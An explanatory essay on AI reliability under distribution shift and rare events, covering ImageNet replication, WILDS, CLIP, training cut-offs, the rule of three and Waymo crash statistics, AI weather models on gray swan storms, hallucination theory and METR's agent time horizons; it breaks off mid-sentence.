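Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep conditions the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. The researchers took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the model that had scored best on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

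The models' ranking hardly changed between the old test and the new one, and every extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This suggests that developers had not tuned their models to the old test, since the newest models should then have lost the most. The progress was real, even though the scores were too sensitive to the choice of photographs.

Most of the drop may have come from how the researchers selected the photographs. They had tried to match the old and new sets by how many workers agreed with each label. With only a few workers per photograph, some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck, which made the new set harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

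*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined larger shifts from real applications, using ten datasets. Models detected tumours in tissue slides with 93.2% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data but 70.3% at another hospital. This comparison can't rule out that the other hospital's slides were simply harder to classify.

For some datasets, Koh and colleagues could make a fairer comparison by replacing part of the training data with examples from the new conditions, then testing the original and retrained models on the same new data. Accuracy at identifying land use from satellite images in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and accuracy at finding wheat heads rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. The images therefore contained the information needed for better answers, but the original models had lacked suitable training examples.

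Special training methods helped much less. Koh and colleagues tried three methods meant to make models ignore differences between places or groups, and on the tumour slides all three did worse on average than ordinary training. The main exception was a dataset of online comments, where one method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%.

WILDS probably exaggerates how harmful a typical shift is, because its creators chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, such as changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars.

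### Broader training data

Training a model on more varied data can help prepare it for new conditions. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, lost less accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet than earlier models with similar scores on the original. However, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that adapting it to ImageNet removed its advantage over the most robust earlier models.

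*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness, including the size of its training set and its use of captions. The variety of the training data explained most of the improvement in robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP recognises sketches and other drawings largely because its training data contained similar pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP was less robust than models trained on ImageNet when images were artificially altered.

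So CLIP's advantage came mostly from having seen more kinds of images, and it was not much better at handling kinds it had never seen. The difference doesn't matter for identifying sketches if the training data included them, but it matters more when conditions are too new or too rare to appear in the data, such as an unprecedented storm. Varied training data hasn't eliminated the problem for language models either. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) finds substantial drops in performance when they have to pick out times and events in unfamiliar kinds of text.

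### Events after the training cut-off

Even the broadest training data cannot include events that happen after it is collected. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31,510 questions they generated from news published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell at an annual rate of about 4% before its training cut-off and 19% after it.

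Access to recent news articles improved the answers, but accuracy still fell over time. For most models, it fell even when they received the article containing the answer, although they then answered around 90% of the questions correctly. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models lacked up-to-date language as well as up-to-date facts. Another possibility is that later questions were harder.

Difficulty can vary from year to year. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6. On questions about news from 2007 to 2020, the models scored higher for later years, but on predicting citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, they scored lower for later years. The training cut-off can't explain the rise in news scores, because all the news was years old when the models came out.

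Thomas and colleagues also trained a separate small language model on web text from each year and tested it on text from other years. To control for difficulty, they compared each model with the one trained on the test year. The further apart the years, the worse the model did, and performance fell more when a model from an earlier year predicted later text than the other way round. This is good evidence that time itself causes a shift, although part of the shift came from changes in which websites the data covered.

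A drop in performance after the training cut-off may also mean that earlier success depended on memory. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. All five earned much lower returns in late 2024 than in a test on 2021 prices. Two six-month periods are a small sample, but a model trained on text about 2021 can seem to forecast that year. The cut-off itself can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the dates developers give can be wrong by months or even years.

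Whether accuracy declines after a model's training cut-off also depends on the type of question. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, and found no decline after their cut-offs. Accuracy did decline when the models had to fill in words removed from the same papers. A cut-off may therefore affect recall of a text's exact wording more than understanding of its subject.

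### How quickly new data can help

Developers can update a model without retraining it from scratch. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models further training on web pages collected after the models' cut-offs. On Daily Oracle, Dai and colleagues' question set, five of the six improved on questions about events after the original cut-off. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average results on thirteen other tests changed by no more than 0.01.

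Five of the six models also improved on events that happened after the new training data ended, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The models can't have memorised those answers, so more recent background knowledge probably helped. But the gains are small, and repeating the training changed the results by up to 0.015.

New data can also make models less dependent on features such as the scanner mark. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a way to train tissue models to treat images of matching tissue alike, whichever of five scanners and ten stains produced them. The researchers measured how often similar images shared a tissue type instead of a medical centre. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven models scored between 0.47 and 0.86 before the training and between 0.84 and 0.91 after it. The models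 also got better at matching tissue across scanners in tests on equipment and stains outside the training data. The robustness scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used them to choose the final version of each model. Calibration got worse for several models.

Distribution shift is therefore irreducible only for someone who has to rely on a fixed set of training data, and how long that lasts depends on how soon data from the new conditions arrive. In the scanner example, the mark and the symptom would conflict for about 9 of the first 50 patients if nothing had changed. At the new hospital they conflict for about 21, so staff can tell that something has changed before they confirm any diagnoses. They can't yet tell which clue has failed, because a hospital where medicine hides the symptom would have nearly as many conflicts. Once doctors confirm the diagnoses of those 21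 patients, they will find that the symptom was right for about 17. If medicine were hiding the symptom, it would have been right for only one or two.

The hospital can then switch to the symptom, after making about a dozen extra wrong diagnoses among the first 50 patients. But if the mark's accuracy changed every month and doctors needed two months to confirm a diagnosis, retraining would always come too late. The hospital would do better to ignore the mark and accept being right 85% of the time.

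## Rare events

The hospital's staff could tell within 50 patients that the two clues conflicted too often. If the problem had affected one patient in a million, they might never have seen it. The common claim that AI can't cope with rare events can mean that nobody can predict them, that nobody can show that a system handles them reliably, or that no system can withstand them.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Nobody can predict the date of Tokyo's next large earthquake, but engineers can design a tower that will survive it. The tower may be strong enough even if no one can test it in a real earthquake of that size, so a system may be much more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Only the claim about prediction concerns irreducible error.

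### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing on each independent trial. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we can set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with three failures it becomes 7.8.

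A tester with no other evidence would need three million trials even if the system were perfect. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

### Driverless miles

In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Small improvements take the longest to demonstrate, and a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would need about 6 billion miles.

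No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time, according to GlobalSpec. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. With no deaths in 10 million miles, the true death rate could still be 30 times the rate for human drivers.

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures imply that they had been in about three crashes causing serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. When three events are observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, so we can be 95% confident that Waymo's rate is below 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

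Waymo also reports statistically significant reductions of 82% in both crashes with any reported injury and crashes that set off an airbag. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists fell significantly too. The figures for some rarer types of crash are not yet conclusive. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test whether its cars reduce deaths. Even if nobody had died, 271 million miles would barely be enough to show that the cars match the national average. But if the cars reduce deaths as much as they reduce serious injuries, Waymo may soon have driven far enough to show it. One death in 470 million miles would be enough to show a death rate below the national average, and Waymo has been adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

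Waymo published these figures, but they rely on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. They exclude freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. But the estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes has been stable, at 92% in an earlier Waymo update, 94% in the June 2026 update and 95% now.

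Kalra and Paddock were right that developers couldn't collect this evidence before letting the public use the cars. But *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that road miles are never the only evidence, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions first. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in 100 million trials, but see a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail once in 100,000. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the probability of the flaw drops to about 0.5%. This takes far fewer than 300 million trials, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the engineers' original estimate. According to the post, though, strong claims remain hard to prove.

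### Each further nine

Engineers often measure reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes the same amount of work. After a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, Karpathy thought the finished product was very close. By the exact version of the rule of three, one perfect ride shows only, with 95% confidence, that a car fails on fewer than 95% of rides.

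A system with one nine, or 90% reliability, fails on 100 of 1,000 rides. With two nines it fails on 10, and with three nines on 1. Each added nine removes fewer failures than the last, but the remaining failures are rarer and harder to find. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

His rule is only a rough estimate from experience, but it makes slow progress look less like evidence of a limit. If each nine takes two years, the failure rate falls tenfold every two years, even though a passenger may hardly notice the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%. Demonstrating each nine takes ten times as many trials as the last, so developers may reach a level of reliability long before they can demonstrate it.

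The steps would stop if some failures were irreducible. If other drivers caused an unavoidable crash on one ride in 10,000, no amount of work on the car would achieve a fifth nine. Waymo's figures may hint at this. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. A car can do little about someone who hits it from behind. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the total is still far below the human benchmark.

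### Heavy tails and black swans

Knowing how often something happens is especially hard when a few extreme events matter more than all the others. People's heights have a thin-tailed distribution, in which values quickly become very rare as they get more extreme. In a normal distribution, for example, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times rarer than one more than two above it.

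In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly, often as a power of the size:

P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−a)

If a = 1, an event twice as large is half as likely, whatever the starting size. Financial losses and damage from disasters often have heavy tails.

Suppose an insurer faces one loss a year, with these probabilities:

| Loss | Chance each year | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
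| $1 million | 90% | $0.9 million |
| $10 million | 9% | $0.9 million |
| $100 million | 0.9% | $0.9 million |
| $1 billion | 0.09% | $0.9 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million |

The true average is $4.6 million a year, but a century of records has a 90% chance of containing no loss of $1 billion or more. A typical century has 90 losses of $1 million, 9 of $10 million and one of $100 million, for an average of $2.8 million. An insurer that based its prices on that average would eventually go bankrupt. If one of the small losses had been $1 billion instead, the average would have been $12.8 million, which is much too high.

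Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, made this problem famous in *The Black Swan* (2007). He defines a black swan as an event that lies outside past experience, has an extreme effect and seems explicable only afterwards. He argues that in heavy-tailed fields, past data contain the least information about the most important events, so people shouldn't trust estimates of their probability. One of his examples is a turkey that a farmer feeds daily for 1,000 days and then kills. Just before its death, the turkey could use the rule of three to be 95% confident that the chance of a bad day is below 0.3%. The calculation fails because the days are not independent trials under constant conditions.

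Taleb's argument is strong against anyone who claims to know exactly how often disasters happen, but weaker against forecasts of a particular event. The insurer may have no idea how often a $1 billion hurricane will strike, but a meteorologist can still forecast one several days ahead.

People can also foresee some events that have never happened. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* quotes the climate scientists Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel, who call such events gray swans. People would not predict them from historical records alone, but might with physical knowledge. Gray swans therefore pose a difficulty for AI weather models, which learn mostly from historical records.

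### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing storms from the training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories. Others lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. Sun and colleagues tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

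The versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the one trained without strong storms couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. An operator who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this failure.

The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one region did better. They could forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Hassanzadeh told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that this was encouraging and unexpected. The team reached the same conclusion in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, which examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

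The experiment is good evidence that FourCastNet needed examples of strong storms, because only the training data changed. The errors are also reducible, since the version whose training data included strong storms from other regions made a better forecast from the same observations. But the experiment tested only one model, which gives a single forecast instead of a range of possibilities.

### Record-breaking weather

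Weather that breaks local records is a less artificial test. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared three AI models with the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much. Their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

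Critics reply that the comparison was unfair to the AI models, which were trained to minimize squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 35°C or 41°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C, so a model that minimized squared error perfectly would never predict a record. A physics-based model that produced one of the two temperatures at random would predict a record half the time, even though its average squared error would be 18, compared with 9 for the 38°C forecast.

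An ensemble avoids this problem by producing many forecasts, so users can see how many break the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on land temperatures in 2022. For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

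Simple statistical corrections to the physics-based ensemble reduced its misses to between 9% and 16%, although its Brier score for records was still worse than the AI models'. The results also depend on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Two standard datasets contained about 620,000 and 800,000 record-breaking cases, but shared only about 320,000. The AI models lost much of their advantage when scored against the other dataset. They did better again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin, and about half of the stations' records were still hotter than every AI forecast.

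*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) looked at larger margins. In forecasts of heat records two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one on a measure that covers both the chance and the size of a record. For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to 55% to 62%. This is limited evidence that the AI models extrapolate well, because only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. The results for extreme cold are better evidence, because all four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble in the cases where such cold occurred. On wind records, one of the four did worse than the physics-based ensemble.

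AI models have also had mixed results with tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but underestimated the storms' strongest winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the older Pangu-Weather was better than physics-based models at predicting most storm tracks but worse when a storm turned suddenly.

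Larger ensembles may help forecast the rarest outcomes. If an outcome has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 independent forecasts has a 61% chance of missing it, while an ensemble of 1,000 will almost certainly include it. AI models make ensembles of this size practical. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that can produce 1,000 forecasts at once, and reports that these capture rare events better than the usual 50.

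AI models can therefore predict many events that break local records. This doesn't show that they can predict weather unlike anything in their training data, because a heatwave that is new to London may resemble one in that data from Madrid.

### How systems cope with rare events

Simulated cases help with prediction and demonstration. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022. With those changes, the simulated storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but had lower pressure at its centre. Developers could add such storms to an AI model's training data, and emergency planners could prepare for them.

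Simulation can also reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate reliability. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 100,000, and this is the only situation in which a driverless car might fail. To show that the car fails on fewer than one trip in a million, testers need only show that it fails in fewer than one in ten of these situations. That takes about 30 simulated cases instead of three million ordinary trips. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

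This evidence is only as reliable as the simulator and the list of dangerous situations. If the car also fails when a mattress falls off a lorry, tests with 30 simulated children will not reveal that. Simulation therefore works much better for rare events that people can imagine than for Taleb's black swans.

Safety margins can help systems withstand rare events, often without any prediction of the cause. A car that stays well behind the one in front can stop in time whether the driver ahead brakes for a child or a mattress. But margins are less effective against heavy tails. If floods were normally distributed, raising a wall from four to five standard deviations above the average flood would make overflows about 110 times rarer. In the insurance example, holding a reserve of $1 billion instead of $100 million makes a loss that exceeds the reserve only about ten times less likely. Taleb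 advises limiting the possible harm, as an insurer does when it caps its payouts.

Fallback behaviour also helps systems withstand failures. In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can request information from a remote worker. A second system can take over if the first one breaks. If each fails independently once in 1,000 trials, both fail together once in a million, and testers need only a few thousand trials of each system to demonstrate that rate for each. They also have to show that the failures are independent. If 1% of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flat battery, both will fail together about 11 times in a million trials.

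Abstention, or declining to answer, helps against rare events as well as attackers. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 cases, and 90% of its failures are among the 1% of cases it rates as most unusual. If it passes those cases to a person, its own failure rate drops to about one in 10,000, raising its reliability from 99.9% to about 99.99%. People still have to be available to handle the 1%, and they may get some of those cases wrong.

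Abstention doesn't make rare events more predictable, and it works only if the system recognizes when it can't predict reliably. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than on any July day in the 1979–2017 records that Wessel and colleagues used. The physics-based ensemble's forecasts had converged as the day approached, which would normally justify more confidence, but twelve hours ahead all of them were too low.

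## Made-up answers and failures on long tasks

Chatbots also get settled facts wrong, even though these, unlike London's temperature on a future day, can be looked up. In one test, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A plausible but false statement like this is called a hallucination.

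AI systems also fail at long tasks, such as writing a large program, even when they can do each part separately. Some authors argue that made-up answers, failures on long tasks, or both are inevitable. A right answer usually exists in both cases, so the errors are irreducible only if no possible system could find it.

### From judging statements to making them

Developers first train a language model to imitate a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train the resulting base model further to be helpful and truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model will make certain errors even if its training text contains none.

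The proof uses the base model as a classifier that judges whether statements are valid. Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/E. Its test consists half of valid statements from the source of the training text and half of randomly chosen false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of false statements the model makes ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

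The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own statements exceed the threshold and how often statements in the training text do. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose a model has to state a person's birthday and knows nothing about it, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, as we would expect from picking a date at random.

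The formula also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Language models process text as tokens, which makes it hard for them to identify individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spells the word out and counts correctly. This error is reducible because the question contained the letters.

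### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to read a birthday to learn it. Kalai and colleagues use a method dating back to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model has missed. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthday doesn't appear in the text at all. A base model that imitates the text will state those birthdays as confidently as the ones it has read, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The researchers therefore expect it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

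That figure is an approximation for very large amounts of data. The full theorem subtracts a term for sampling error, so even for a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

The theory fits some of the patterns in models' errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear many times in their training data. But the bound for facts seen once doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, since most publications also appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, suggests that the fault lies in how neural networks store titles, since a simple database would do better.

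It also applies only to a system that answers from memory. A system with a search tool may be able to find someone's birthday if a newspaper published it in an obituary. This is Young's distinction between more data and different data.

The definition of a hallucination also matters. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Even a correct proof of a new theorem would count. The 2025 version avoids this by sorting statements into valid and false ones from the start.

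### Why models guess, and what it costs to stop

If a model answers "I don't know" much more often than that answer appears in its training text, δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

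Developers train models further after pretraining, so they could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a chance p of being right should answer if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only a little.

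OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

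These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2026) provide a better test. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The published scores imply the following results, with the figures before and after the change:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
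|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

By abstaining, Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones it avoided, and the other three models lost fewer right answers per wrong answer avoided. Abstaining was therefore worthwhile for all four if a wrong answer does at least a little over half as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer to a medical question almost certainly does that much harm, but someone brainstorming team names may prefer the guesses.

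This loss of right answers is partly due to the crude method, which discards a right answer whenever the second attempt is wrong. A model that was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones would lose fewer of them. The four models could also be better calibrated. Even when the researchers told them that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points, all four guessed so often without the consistency check that their total scores were negative, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

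A search tool lets models look up facts they lack, but when a search finds nothing, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. A model that abstains avoids giving a wrong answer, but the user still doesn't have the information.

### Arguments from the limits of computation

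*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that no computer program can avoid hallucination, however it is trained. The paper imagines a numbered list of language models, which can include every model proposed so far, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

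With a small change to the argument, each model makes infinitely many errors. If the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, the fifth model, for example, is wrong about the fifth question and all later ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that any language model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

The proof is valid, but it relies on correct answers defined to contradict the models' outputs. The answers to ordinary factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, don't depend on a model's response. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question, so a model that answers "I don't know" normally counts as hallucinating. The program with the database and the calculator would too, even though it never gives a false answer.

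Some real questions can't be answered correctly in every case by any program. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. But people who use computers every day seldom run into this limit, because they rarely need an answer for every possible program.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this reply precise. They accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but point out that those inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 10,000 words correctly and every longer question incorrectly. It is wrong on infinitely many questions, but if only one in a billion of the questions it receives is longer than 10,000 words, its error rate is one in a billion.

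They prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone wants, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They attribute the hallucinations that occur in practice to problems with the data or the algorithm.

The amount of training data this result requires can be enormous. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language or facts, so learning the answer to one question need not help with any other. In the worst case, a model would have to see nearly every likely question during training, and there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 letters and spaces. Models can learn at all because real facts are far more regular than this worst case, but the proof doesn't establish how much data they need. It refutes the claim that computability theory explains today's hallucinations, but it doesn't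 show that anyone can get rid of them.

Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved a related result in 2025. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim. They show that if a system is safe and people can assume it is, there are problems that people can provably solve but the system can't. The system can stay safe by leaving those problems unanswered, so the result is a limit on capability. It doesn't show that such problems are common in useful work.

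The philosopher Luciano Floridi conjectured in the same year that no AI system can combine provable certainty with broad scope. For example, a chatbot can answer many more kinds of questions than a calculator, but its answers aren't guaranteed to be correct as the calculator's are. The conjecture is plausible, but a chatbot that uses a calculator for arithmetic gains certainty about some of its answers without becoming narrower. Even if every broad system must carry some risk of error, that risk could be one in ten or one in ten billion.

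### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that a language model's errors accumulate as it produces more text. If every step has a probability e of an error that ruins the result, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A system that is 99% reliable at each step would then complete 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the system checks each step and corrects nine in ten errors, the error rate per step drops to 0.1% and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

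Both calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose a system never makes an error on 90% of tasks but has a 10% chance of error at every step on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of 100-step tasks because all its errors fall in the other 10%.

Dependence between errors can also make a check less useful, because a model that checks its own work may have the same blind spots as when it did the work. If it corrects only half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps is 61% instead of 90%.

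LeCun's argument also assumes that an error can't be corrected. Programmers often make mistakes, then find them when the program fails a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, compared failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to find information themselves.

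### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR's paper introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI agent can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave agents 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and fitted a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, had been doubling about every seven months.

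Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% time horizon.

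The model also implies that each additional nine of required reliability shortens the time horizon about tenfold. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would take about two years to recover that loss, which fits Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted the early results fairly well. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about four times shorter, at 15 minutes compared with 59, and across the AI models in METR's paper it was four to six times shorter. The gap later grew. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about eleven times shorter. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

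In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

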